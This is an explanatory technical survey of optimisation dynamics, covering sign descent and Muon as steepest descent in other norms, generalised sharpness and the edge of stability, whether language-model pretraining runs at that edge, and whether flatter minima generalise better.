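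The model is consistent with the stability results. In the image classifiers that Andreyev and Beneventano trained, smaller batches always lowered the level at which S settled, so there is good evidence that small batches lead to flatter solutions in such networks. The model shows only that gradient noise does not always have this effect. The model also assumes small learning rates and labels that the network cannot fit exactly. With a perfect fit, every example's gradient is zero at every minimum, so the second term no longer favours one minimum over another. When unequal label noise pushes SGD towards sharper solutions, the drift presumably stops at the stability limit, but the model cannot be used to test this because it leaves out the instability.

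## What if the update cannot be linearised, as with sign descent and Muon?

The Jacobian test needs an update map that is smooth around the minimum, and some optimisers don't have one. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every parameter by the same amount:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η sign(∇L(θₜ))

RMSProp becomes sign descent when its running average has no memory (β₂ = 0) and ε is negligible. Muon, an increasingly popular optimiser for language models, does something similar to whole matrices of weights.

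### Steepest descent in other norms

Any gradient matrix G factors as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular unit columns and Σ is diagonal. The positive entries of Σ, called singular values, measure how strongly G stretches different inputs. Muon replaces them all with 1, so its step is −ηUVᵀ. If G has full rank, UVᵀ is the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix, which is a matrix whose singular values all equal 1. For a 2×2 gradient with 3 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, UVᵀ is the identity matrix, so both diagonal weights move equally far.

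Muon stands for "MomentUm Orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz" (*Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, 2026). In practice, Muon applies the replacement to a running sum of past gradients. Computing U and V exactly at every step would be too slow, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz iteration, which repeatedly applies a polynomial to the matrix. This leaves U and V unchanged and pushes the singular values towards 1.

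Sign descent and Muon are both forms of steepest descent, as Bernstein and Newhouse explain in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024). If g is the gradient, choose the step d that minimises

g·d + ‖d‖²/(2η)

The first part is lower for steps that go further downhill, and the second is higher for longer steps. The best step depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring length. Let v be the step of length 1 with the largest g·v, and let γ be that value. A step −cv gives −cγ + c²/(2η), which is smallest at c = ηγ, so the best step is −ηγv.

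| Length of a step | v | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | g divided by its length | Euclidean length of g |
| Largest absolute entry | Signs of the entries of g | Sum of absolute entries |
| Largest singular value | UVᵀ | Sum of singular values |

The Euclidean row gives ordinary gradient descent. Sign descent and Muon leave out the factor γ, so their steps always have length η. The versions that keep γ are called unnormalised sign descent and spectral descent. Measuring a step by its largest singular value makes sense for a layer, because a step of length η then changes the layer's output by at most η times the length of its input.

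### No Jacobian at the minimum

At a minimum the gradient is zero and sign descent doesn't move, but from any other point, however close, it moves a distance η. The update map is therefore discontinuous at the minimum and has no derivative there. The derivative doesn't help elsewhere either, because where no gradient entry is zero, a small displacement doesn't change the signs, and J is the identity matrix whatever the curvature. Muon's update map is also discontinuous at the minimum.

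The unnormalised methods don't jump there, because γ shrinks to zero along with the gradient. But the slope of their update at the minimum depends on the direction of approach. On the loss ½(x² + y²) with η = 0.1, unnormalised sign descent takes (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.8) and (1, −1) to (0.8, −0.8). The point (3, 1) is twice the first plus the second, so a linear map would take it to (2.4, 0.8). Sign descent takes it to (2.6, 0.6) instead, so no matrix describes the update, even very close to the minimum.

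### The cycle of sign descent

On the one-parameter loss ½λx², sign descent subtracts η from x when x is positive and adds η when it is negative. With η = 0.1 and a start at 1.03, ten steps bring x to 0.03, after which it alternates between −0.07 and 0.03. Every run ends in a two-step cycle like this within η of the minimum, unless it lands exactly on zero. The curvature λ does not affect the path. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, make the same point about sign descent in the limit of small steps. RMSProp and Adam approach the same limit as their steps shrink if their memory settings stay fixed.

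In the symmetric cycle, x alternates between η/2 and −η/2. The gradient then has size λη/2, so the curvature λ divided by the gradient size is 2/η. Ma and colleagues found that RMSProp settles into this cycle on ½x² for several values of β₂. In a lopsided cycle, the ratio is 1/|x|, which differs between the two points. With η = 0.1, for example, a cycle between 0.03 and −0.07 gives ratios of about 33 and 14, while 2/η is 20. The two distances from the minimum always add up to η, so the average gradient size is λη/2, and λ divided by that average is 2/η in every such cycle.

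Researchers often report sharpness divided by gradient size for sign descent and Muon. We can learn little about how flat the region is from a ratio near 2/η, because the curvature λ could be 1 or 1,000,000 and the gradient size would adjust to give the same ratio. For gradient descent at the edge of stability, the curvature itself has to stay near 2/η. To find out whether sign descent or Muon has reached a flatter region, we need to know λ itself.

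### When does the loss fall?

Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, avoid the Jacobian by looking at the change in loss over one step. They define the curvature along the step, κ, by

L(θ + d) = L(θ) + g·d + ½κ‖d‖²

This is the κ from the exact version of the descent lemma, except that the optimiser's own norm now measures length. The unnormalised step d = −ηγv has length ηγ, and g·d = −ηγ². Substituting both gives

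L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) = −ηγ²(1 − ηκ/2)

If the gradient is not zero, the loss falls exactly when κ is below 2/η. For steps of fixed length η, the loss changes by −ηγ(1 − ηκ/(2γ)), so it falls exactly when κ/γ is below 2/η. On ½λx² this ratio is 1/|x|, so sign descent lowers the loss only when x is more than η/2 from the minimum.

In slides for a conference talk, Islamov and colleagues call this identity a tautology. If the loss first falls steadily and later goes up and down, κ has to rise to 2/η and then fluctuate around it, in any network and with any norm. A testable prediction requires a measure of curvature that does not depend on the step just taken.

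### Generalised sharpness

The measure they propose is the generalised sharpness, the largest curvature over all directions of unit length in the optimiser's norm:

S_N = max dᵀHd over all d with ‖d‖ = 1

If the Hessian hardly changes over one step, κ cannot be much larger than S_N. S_N is the ordinary sharpness S when length is Euclidean, and the preconditioned sharpness when ‖d‖² = dᵀPd, where P is a preconditioner. For a method that updates only the layer with the largest gradient, S_N is the largest top eigenvalue among the layers' own Hessians, provided the full Hessian has no negative eigenvalues.

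S_N is hard to compute when the norm is the largest absolute entry. If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, the maximum is reached by some direction whose entries are all 1 or −1, but there are 2ᵖ such directions for p parameters. The problem is NP-hard and equivalent to finding the lowest-energy state of a spin glass, a disordered magnet. S_N can also be very large, because a direction with all entries ±1 has squared Euclidean length p. One of the runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, for which the threshold 2/η is ten million.

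Islamov and colleagues therefore estimate S_N with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, starting from a random direction d. Each round computes Hd, finds the unit step v best aligned with Hd, and moves d part of the way towards v. For sign descent, v consists of the signs of Hd, and for Muon, it is the semi-orthogonal matrix that Muon would compute from Hd. After 50 rounds, they rescale d to unit length and record the curvature along it. They usually repeat this from five random starts and keep the largest result.

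Each result is the curvature along an actual unit direction, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. For the layer-by-layer method, where a formula gives the true value, one start usually gave too low an estimate, but 15 starts matched the true value almost everywhere. The estimate for sign descent also needed several starts. Extra starts made little difference for spectral descent, which is encouraging, but all the searches could have stopped at the same local maximum, below the true one.

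### Experiments on networks

The experiments used full-batch gradients to train fully connected and convolutional networks, including a ResNet and a VGG, on CIFAR-10 with squared error, and a Transformer to predict Shakespeare's text with cross-entropy. With unnormalised sign descent and spectral descent, S_N rose to 2/η and then stayed near it or slightly above.

Ordinary sharpness, S, stayed far below 2/η in the ResNet and the VGG, which Islamov and colleagues take as a sign that it is the wrong measure for these methods. But S can never exceed S_N. For sign descent, this is because a direction whose largest entry is 1 has a Euclidean length of at least 1, and the same bound holds for spectral descent. They got more convincing evidence by replacing the loss with its quadratic approximation partway through a run of spectral descent. The two loss curves stayed close together before S_N reached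 2/η, but afterwards the run on the quadratic quickly diverged.

For sign descent and spectral descent with steps of fixed length, S_N/γ also hovered around 2/η. This is weaker evidence because γ can adjust to any curvature, as it does in the cycle on ½λx².

One observation has no counterpart in gradient descent. In a run of unnormalised sign descent, the network's outputs began to oscillate around step 300, although S_N did not reach 2/η until about step 450. On the quadratic approximation from step 300, the oscillation neither grew nor died out. Islamov and colleagues leave the cause open, but a two-parameter loss behaves in the same way:

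L(x, y) = ½λx² − y

Here γ is λ|x| + 1, because the slope along y always has size 1. Unnormalised sign descent moves both parameters by ηγ, so the constant slope along y keeps x moving even when it is almost at its minimum. If λ is below 2/η, x ends up alternating between ±η/(2 − ηλ). At η = 0.1, where the threshold is 20, x oscillates with amplitude 0.1 for λ = 10 and 1 for λ = 19. Gradient descent would take x to zero in both cases. A steady slope in some directions may therefore be enough to make a network oscillate below the threshold.

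Islamov and colleagues also tested why S_N is often above 2/η. They suspect that, as already proposed for gradient descent, several directions are unstable at once and recomputing the maximum at every step always picks the highest. In one run, they instead kept the steepest direction from step 1,000 and tracked the curvature along it. This curvature stayed much closer to 2/η than the recomputed maximum did.

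### Several thresholds at once

On a quadratic with positive curvature in every direction, gradient descent converges from every start if the top Hessian eigenvalue is below 2/η, and diverges from almost every start if it is above. For other norms, Islamov and colleagues proved that the unnormalised method converges from every start if S_N is below 2/η. When S_N is above 2/η, they proved divergence only from starts on a single line, along the direction of greatest curvature, where each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηS_N. Divergence looked much more common in their experiments, but they left open whether it is the general rule.

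A learning rate above 2/S_N does not guarantee divergence in every norm, as Zaika and Shumaylov (2026) showed in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*. Among norms whose unit ball is smooth and curved everywhere, only those that come from an inner product, such as the Euclidean and preconditioned norms, guarantee that descent diverges from almost every starting point on every quadratic. For any other norm in this class, there is a quadratic on which descent still converges from a set of starting points with positive volume at some learning rate above 2/S_N.

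Their two-dimensional example measures length by

‖x‖² = √(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴) + (x₁² + x₂²)/√2

and uses a Hessian with 5/(2√2) on the diagonal and −1/(2√2) off it. The method preserves two directions that also attract their neighbours:

| Direction | Curvature in this norm | Largest stable η | Multiplier at η = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1.5 | 4/3 | −1.4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | −0.6 |

At learning rates between 4/3 and 2, runs that align with (1, −1) diverge, while those that align with (1, 1) converge. Runs from about a third of all starting directions converge.

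Gradient descent on the same quadratic has only one threshold, because a run near (1, 1) doesn't stay there. At η = 1, just above the threshold of 0.94, each step makes the component along the steeper direction, (1, −1), about 2.7 times larger relative to the component along (1, 1), so the run turns towards (1, −1) and diverges. By contrast, in the other norm at η = 1.6, each step shrinks a small deviation from (1, 1) to a third of its relative size.

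Zaika and Shumaylov also construct two-dimensional examples with any number of thresholds, and others with thresholds arbitrarily far apart. This makes underestimating S_N more serious. In the example above, a Frank–Wolfe search that stopped at (1, 1) would put the threshold at 2 and miss the instability that begins at 4/3.

The theorem does not cover sign descent or Muon, because their norms have corners. For unnormalised sign descent, Islamov and colleagues mention in their slides a quadratic on which a set of starting points with positive volume converges above the threshold. For spectral descent, Zaika and Shumaylov found that the mechanism in their example fails near matrices of full rank. A preserved direction with curvature λ begins to attract neighbouring directions only when η passes 2/λ, and displacements along it start to grow at the same point. This fits the quick divergence of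 spectral descent on quadratic approximations of real networks, but the analysis is local and does not apply to Muon's fixed-length steps.

### Muon above the threshold for adaptive methods

In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Islamov and colleagues. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 200 tanh units on a small part of CIFAR-10, with squared error, full batches and momentum of 0.9. Muon's step is a matrix times its momentum, so they treated the inverse of that matrix as a preconditioner and computed the preconditioned sharpness. For a fixed preconditioner, the stability threshold would be 3.8/η. Muon's preconditioned sharpness rose above this value at both learning rates they tried, but the loss did not diverge. In the same network, Adam oscillated around its predicted threshold and RMSProp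 stayed slightly above its own.

Unsurprisingly, Muon does not diverge, since its steps cannot grow. On a quadratic with positive curvature, the loss-change identity shows that Muon without momentum lowers the loss whenever γ is above ηS_N/2. It therefore always lowers the loss far from the minimum, at any learning rate. This argument does not apply directly with momentum, but the steps still have bounded length, so the parameters cannot grow exponentially.

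Sign descent helps explain why one measure stays near its threshold while the other rises above it. Its preconditioner P has the gradient sizes |gᵢ| on the diagonal. If no entry of d exceeds 1 in size, dᵀPd is at most the sum of the |gᵢ|, which is γ. The ratio dᵀHd/dᵀPd is therefore at least dᵀHd/γ, so the preconditioned sharpness is at least S_N/γ. The same argument works for Muon, with singular values in place of entries.

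Consider sign descent on ½(x² + y²) with η = 0.1, so that 2/η is 20. Suppose x is in the symmetric cycle and y in a lopsided one:

| Point | S_N/γ | Preconditioned sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.01) | 33 | 100 |
| (−0.05, −0.09) | 14 | 20 |

The run repeats these two points forever. At the first point the gradient along y is nearly zero, so if the preconditioner were fixed, we would expect strong instability in y. But by the next step that gradient is nine times larger, and the preconditioner has grown with it. The smallest gradient entry can therefore make the preconditioned sharpness very large without affecting stability. In Muon, the smallest singular value can do the same.

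Momentum doesn't change this much. In a pure two-step oscillation with momentum of 0.9, the gradient is 1.9 times as large as the momentum matrix. If S_N/γ is 2/η, the lower limit on the preconditioned sharpness is 3.8/η, which is the threshold Čović and colleagues used. Unequal singular values can only raise this limit. The two results are therefore compatible, although neither group measured both quantities on the same Muon run.

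Čović and colleagues suggest a different cause, which they did not test. Adam and RMSProp rescale each parameter separately, whereas Muon's preconditioner mixes parameters, so its steps may be poorly aligned with the steepest preconditioned directions. Poor alignment does occur in the example, where the steepest direction at the first point is the y axis but the step moves x and y equally. However, the preconditioned sharpness can differ from 2/η even when the preconditioner does not mix parameters. When Islamov and colleagues trained a network with RMSProp, the preconditioned sharpness settled near 2/η only when β₂ was close to 1, and it was often well above 2/η when β₂ was small. The more likely cause is that the preconditioner changes too quickly for the frozen calculation to apply. Čović and colleagues also report that sharper solutions have a larger generalisation gap under Muon.

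### Loss balance without reversal

When gradient descent sits exactly at its threshold on a one-parameter quadratic, the loss stays constant and each step undoes the one before. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, show that these two properties come apart for Muon, even without momentum. One of their examples amounts to a loss equal to half the squared distance between a weight matrix and its target. The gradient is then the displacement itself, and each Muon step subtracts η from every singular value. Take two starting points with these singular values, in units of η:

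- 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 become −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. All three change sign, so the next step exactly reverses this one.
- 0.1, 1.1 and 1.2 become −0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Only one changes sign, so the next step points partly the same way, with a cosine of 1/3 between the two.

In both cases κ/γ is 1.25/η and the loss falls by 0.9η². The curvature along the step therefore determines the change in loss but not whether the optimiser is bouncing back and forth.

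Small batches also lower the threshold, because a step computed from a noisy batch makes less progress down the full gradient than the best possible step. Chen and colleagues write ϱ for the fraction of the best possible progress that a noisy step makes on average. The expected loss falls exactly when κ/γ is below 2ϱ/η, where κ is now an average over batches. With a single parameter, if the batch gradient has the wrong sign 30% of the time, ϱ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the threshold drops from 2/η to 0.8/η.

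In small networks trained with batches from 64 images up to the full data set, κ/γ rose to this lower threshold and fluctuated around it, and Chen and colleagues found much the same in language models of up to a billion parameters. As the batch grew, successive steps came closer to pointing in opposite directions, but they never fully reversed. With small batches they were nearly perpendicular, which could be noise, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Chen and colleagues therefore held the weights of a tiny Transformer fixed and compared the steps that different batches would produce. The cosines between those steps were slightly positive, whereas the cosines between consecutive steps in training were negative. Batch noise can therefore explain why the steps were nearly perpendicular, but they tended to turn back only when the weights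 moved.

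## Do large language models train at the edge of stability?

Large language models train at the edge of stability in many runs, at least in models of up to about 800 million parameters. Whether a run does so depends on the batch size and the learning rate, and studies differ on what counts as being at the edge.

### Obstacles to measurement

Computing one Hessian-vector product is feasible even for a very large model, but tracking the top eigenvalue through training takes many products at many checkpoints. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, point out that eigenvalue solvers can need hundreds of iterations and still fail to converge, and that the fast attention code used in training often doesn't support second derivatives. The detailed spectra that Meterez and colleagues computed for a 150-million-parameter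 model took about 750 gigabytes of memory per checkpoint. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) treats the spectrum of billion-parameter models as infeasible to compute and instead estimates sharpness by perturbing the parameters. The estimate closely followed the true top eigenvalue in a model with 14 million parameters.

Even an exact eigenvalue would not be enough to show whether a model trains at the edge of stability. With small batches, stability also depends on how much the Hessian varies between batches. The threshold also changes during a run, because a typical schedule raises the learning rate η from near zero, holds it constant and then lowers it. With Adam, if a token hardly ever appears, the running average ν of its squared gradients decays almost to zero. When that token appears in the text used to measure curvature, dividing by √ν makes its curvature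 look enormous.

### Simulating the quadratic model

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for the edge of stability by simulation in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* At a checkpoint, they replace the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation and freeze Adam's preconditioner. They then run the optimiser on these quadratics at several multiples of the actual learning rate, using the same sequence of batches each time. The critical learning rate is the smallest of these rates at which the parameters diverge. If it is within 10% of the actual rate, they count the checkpoint as being at the edge.

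For full-batch gradient descent, this definition reduces to the original one, with the sharpness S close to 2/η. With small batches, the simulation includes the variation between batches, so it tests for something close to mean-square stability.

They trained four GPT-style models, with 43, 104, 344 and 787 million parameters, mostly on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They used AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, a slight shrinkage of every parameter at each step. They tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. To limit the problem with rare tokens, they used a small vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and dropped about 6% of the sequences from the data for the simulations.

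### Negative curvature breaks the quadratic model

Without a correction, the simulation diverges at every learning rate, although real training stays stable. It diverges because negative curvature makes a fixed point unstable at any step size, with or without momentum.

Suppose the top preconditioned eigenvalue is at Adam's full-batch threshold of 38/η, and the most negative eigenvalue is −3.8/η, a tenth as large in magnitude. With β₁ = 0.9, a displacement along the negative direction soon grows by 77% per step, or more than a million-fold in 25 steps. At a tenth of the learning rate, it still grows about 47-fold in 25 steps. A positive eigenvalue 10% above the threshold would produce the same 77% growth per step. Negative curvature can therefore hide the instability the test is meant to find.

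Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so the real loss, unlike the quadratic, must stop curving downwards somewhere along that direction.

Cai and colleagues say a Hessian is at the "edge of convexity" when its negative eigenvalues are small compared with the largest positive one but still large enough to make the quadratic model diverge. They report this state in all their language-model training, although not every checkpoint met their criterion, a ratio of at most 0.1 between the most negative eigenvalue and the largest positive one. For the three larger models at the three lowest learning rates, 79 of 90 checkpoints met it. In runs of the smallest model, the ratio fell from about 0.09 to 0.03 or less as the learning rate decayed.

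The most negative eigenvalue is hard to measure, because on a single batch it is on average lower than on the full data. When Cai and colleagues compared ten batches at one checkpoint, the top eigenvectors nearly agreed but the bottom ones were almost perpendicular, so each of these mostly reflected its own batch. They therefore repeatedly multiply a vector by

I − c(A_B + sI)

where A_B is the preconditioned Hessian of a fresh batch (plus a small term for weight decay), c is a small step and s is a trial shift. The differences between batches tend to average out, and the vector grows if the full matrix has an eigenvalue below −s. By trying different values of s, they find the point at which the growth stops.

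The negative eigenvalues that Meterez and colleagues found after Adam's rescaling lay almost entirely in one type of layer, and some were larger in magnitude than the positive ones. They suspect the cause is neurons that are hardly ever active, for which ν has become very small. Cai and colleagues filtered out rare tokens and started their search from the optimiser's momentum, which may have almost no component along the directions associated with these neurons. Their ratio of 0.1 may therefore not hold for the unfiltered Hessian.

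### How close is the critical learning rate?

Cai and colleagues add a quadratic penalty to remove the effect of negative curvature. The penalty raises every eigenvalue by the size of the most negative one. If that eigenvalue is a tenth the size of the top one, the top eigenvalue rises by 10%, which can lower the estimated critical learning rate by about 9%, nearly as much as the tolerance in their definition of the edge.

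With the penalty, the critical learning rate, at which the simulation changed from stable to explosive, was usually close to the actual rate. The table covers runs at eight peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.04, with ten checkpoints each, taken while the rate was constant. The third column shows how many checkpoints had a critical rate 0.9 to 1.2 times the actual rate. The last column shows how many checkpoints at higher peak rates had a critical rate below 0.9 times the actual rate.

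| Parameters | Peak rates at which training stayed near the edge | Near the edge | Past the edge at higher peak rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 million | up to 0.01 | 51 of 60 | 19 of 20 |
| 344 million | up to 0.005 | 43 of 50 | 26 of 30 |
| 787 million | up to 0.00125 | 29 of 30 | 44 of 50 |

Only about 60% of the checkpoints in the lower range meet the stricter 10% criterion. For the largest model, the peak learning rate that worked best, 0.0025, falls in the higher range, so a run can be past the estimated edge and still train well. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the critical learning rate was on average only about a tenth of the actual one, and the final loss was worse.

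Training often left the edge when the learning rate fell. In runs of the smallest model with a peak rate of 0.002, the median critical rate was 1.3 times the new rate after a sudden drop to 60% of the peak, and 1.4 times after a drop to 45%. If the critical rate had not changed, these ratios would have been about 1.7 and 2.2. The model had become less stable after the drop, as progressive sharpening would predict, but not by enough to return to the edge. After a drop to 30%, no tested multiple of the learning rate made training explode at 35 of 41 checkpoints. With a higher peak of 0.008 and a smaller drop, to 70%, most later checkpoints did return to the edge.

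With batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, the smallest model was near the edge for most of training. With batches of 256, it was near the edge only at the first few checkpoints, and no tested multiple caused an explosion from step 3,600 onwards. The learning rate also differed between these runs, because Cai and colleagues scaled it with the square root of the batch size.

They repeated the batch-size comparison on five data sets and estimated for each the smallest batch at which training reaches the edge. This threshold was larger for data sets on which the model could use larger batches without a worse final loss, but the correlation of 0.95 is based on five points from one small model.

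### Is there an edge at every batch size?

Meterez and colleagues disagree that small-batch training leaves the edge. They also simulated a quadratic model with a frozen preconditioner, but varied both batch size and learning rate, from a quarter to four times the original values. They kept only the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, which has no negative eigenvalues, instead of adding a penalty. They trained their model with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences and found an edge at each size. The instability came mainly from noise with small and medium batches, and mainly from the learning rate with large ones.

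They argue that Cai and colleagues could not distinguish these two kinds of instability by changing only the learning rate. That doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because a higher learning rate should also trigger an instability caused by noise. The length of the simulations may matter more. Cai and colleagues ran theirs for 25 or 50 steps and counted an explosion only when the displacement reached 100,000. Meterez and colleagues continued for up to 10% of the training data, or about 4,600 steps with batches of 64, so they could detect much slower growth.

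The reliability of either simulation depends on the stage of training. Meterez and colleagues also replaced the real loss with their convex quadratic and measured how long it predicted the real fall in loss to within 10%. It did so for at most 1.9% of the training budget when they started halfway through training, and for 8.4% to 10% of the budget when they started at the 90% mark. They tested no stretch longer than 10%.

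### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues use a measure called the critical sharpness, which doesn't require the Hessian. It equals 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the optimiser's next update direction would raise the loss. To find η_c, they double or halve a trial rate until they have one value that lowers the loss and one that raises it, then narrow the gap by bisection. The search takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

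For gradient descent on a quadratic, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector. It therefore cannot exceed S. On the quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1, critical sharpness is 10.5 when the gradient has equal components in both directions. One step then lowers the loss at any learning rate below 0.19, but repeated steps diverge at learning rates above 0.1.

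S and critical sharpness can differ for a long time. In full-batch training of small image classifiers, S rose steadily while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to 2/η. Afterwards, critical sharpness stayed closer to 2/η than S did.

For AdamW with weight decay w, Kalra and colleagues derive the threshold

(2/η − w)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

for the preconditioned sharpness. At η = 0.001, 2/η is 2,000, so a typical weight decay of 0.1 makes almost no difference. In GPT-style models, the preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at this threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose again as the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern but stayed below the threshold during the constant phase.

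They then measured critical sharpness in public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its developers first trained it on 4 trillion tokens with a slowly falling learning rate, then on 50 billion tokens of selected text while the rate fell to zero. After a rapid early drop, critical sharpness rose through both stages. This was the first evidence of progressive sharpening in a model of that size. It does not show that OLMo-2 was at the edge of stability, because the threshold also rises as the learning rate falls. In the runs by Cai and colleagues, the threshold often rose faster than the curvature.

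Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, saw a similar early drop in the top eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian in models with 93 and 170 million parameters. It was very low at initialisation, jumped after the first step and then fell sharply. When they cut warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and stalled around the end of warmup. Over part of the range they tested, the best warmup length was proportional to the peak learning rate. They describe the fall in curvature as contrary to progressive sharpening, but curvature can rise after such a fall, as it did in OLMo-2.

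### Muon separates the signs of the edge

When gradient descent on a one-parameter quadratic is at the stability threshold, each step exactly reverses the previous one, the loss stays constant, and instability begins. Chen and colleagues checked whether such signs also appear together in language models with 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained most weight matrices using Muon without momentum and the remaining parameters using AdamW.

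A Muon step leaves the loss unchanged on average when κ/γ equals 2ϱ/η, where κ is the curvature along the step, γ is the size of the gradient in Muon's norm, ϱ is the fraction of the best possible progress that a noisy step makes, and η is the learning rate. In four runs of the 130-million-parameter model, at peak learning rates from 0.02 to 0.12, κ/γ was typically 4% to 6% below this level. The ratio of generalised sharpness, the largest curvature in Muon's norm, to γ was much higher, and it approached its own threshold of 2/η later.

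Successive steps were almost perpendicular, with median cosines between −0.05 and −0.03, whereas exact reversal would give −1. With momentum of 0.95, the median cosine was 0.71, so steps mostly continued in the same direction, but κ/γ still stayed close to the level for loss balance. The billion-parameter model was trained without momentum on about 40 billion tokens at each of three batch sizes. It also stayed near loss balance, and its steps did not reverse direction.

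Chen and colleagues then resumed training a 130-million-parameter model from the same step-7,000 checkpoint with Muon's learning rate halved, unchanged or doubled. The table gives their measurements for the first Muon step after the change.

| Learning rate | κ/γ | Level for loss balance | Average change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15.0 | 30.2 | −0.019 |
| 0.04 | 14.7 | 15.1 | −0.002 |
| 0.08 | 14.2 | 7.5 | +0.133 |

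After 1,000 steps, κ/γ was 9% below the new level in the run with the halved rate and within 1% of it in the run with the doubled rate. The doubled rate led to a lower validation loss at the end of the schedule, although it raised the loss at first. The 22-million-parameter model gave the same result. A learning rate above the point of loss balance can therefore be useful, but these are single runs from one checkpoint per model.

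The return to balance does not show that the model moved to a flatter region, because γ can adjust to the new learning rate while the curvature stays the same, as in the cycle of sign descent.

### Which findings extend to larger models?

The three groups tested for different things:

| Study | Main test for the edge | Optimiser | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | A slightly higher learning rate makes the quadratic model diverge | AdamW | 787 million |
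| Kalra and colleagues | A slightly longer step would raise the loss | AdamW | 7 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | The average step leaves the loss unchanged | Muon without momentum | 1 billion |

The first two tests can disagree even on a quadratic, as in the example with curvatures 20 and 1 at learning rates between 0.1 and 0.19. The first test also doesn't transfer directly to Muon. Muon's steps have a fixed length, so they cannot grow exponentially, and its preconditioned sharpness can exceed the frozen threshold without harm.

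Loss balance should appear in models of any size, because it means only that the loss changes slowly compared with the decrease the gradient predicts. There is direct evidence from one 7-billion-parameter model that curvature rises as the learning rate falls.

The results of Cai and colleagues are harder to extrapolate. The highest peak learning rate at which training stayed near the edge fell from 0.01 to 0.00125 as their models grew, and the largest model trained best above that rate. They trained the three larger models on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-2 was trained on more than 500. Long runs that spend much of training at reduced learning rates may be below the edge for a larger share of it. Whether a larger model reaches the edge at all also depends on its batch-size threshold, which Cai and colleagues estimated only for their 43-million-parameter model.

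## Do flatter solutions generalise better?

Flatter solutions often do better on new data when the training recipes differ in only one setting. When the recipes differ more, sharpness is a much weaker predictor of performance on new data. Two networks that make identical predictions can also have very different sharpness.

### The flat-minima hypothesis

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data, for example its training accuracy minus its test accuracy. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed that flat minima generalise better. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error hardly changes.

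One informal reason to expect flatter solutions to generalise better is that the loss on new data should look like the training loss shifted slightly in parameter space. If the shift is Δ, the loss at the trained solution rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, which is at most ½S‖Δ‖². For a shift of length 0.1, this bound is 0.1 when the sharpness S is 20, and 1 when S is 200. Another reason is that the parameters of a flat minimum can be rounded without raising the loss much, so they take fewer bits to write down, and models with short description lengths tend to generalise well.

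Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues popularised the idea in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training data, until the loss stopped improving. They measured flatness by searching a small box around each solution for the largest rise in loss, expressed as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. The table gives averages over five runs for four of the networks. TIMIT is a set of speech recordings.

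| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Rise in loss, small batch | Rise in loss, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Large batches gave sharper solutions and lower test accuracy every time, but the increase in sharpness was a poor guide to the size of the drop in accuracy. On MNIST, the rise in loss was 167 times larger with large batches, but accuracy was only 0.2 points lower. On CIFAR-100, the rise was 33 times larger and accuracy was 5.3 points lower.

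Batch size could also affect accuracy for reasons other than flatness. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes later work that attributed the accuracy gap to the smaller number of updates in large-batch training and closed it by adjusting that number. By contrast, *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison of more than 40 measures by Jiang and colleagues, in which measures of sharpness predicted generalisation best.

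### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that sharpness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number *a* multiplies its output by *a*. In a network with one hidden layer, we can therefore multiply the first layer's weights by *a* and divide the second layer's by *a* without changing the function the network computes.

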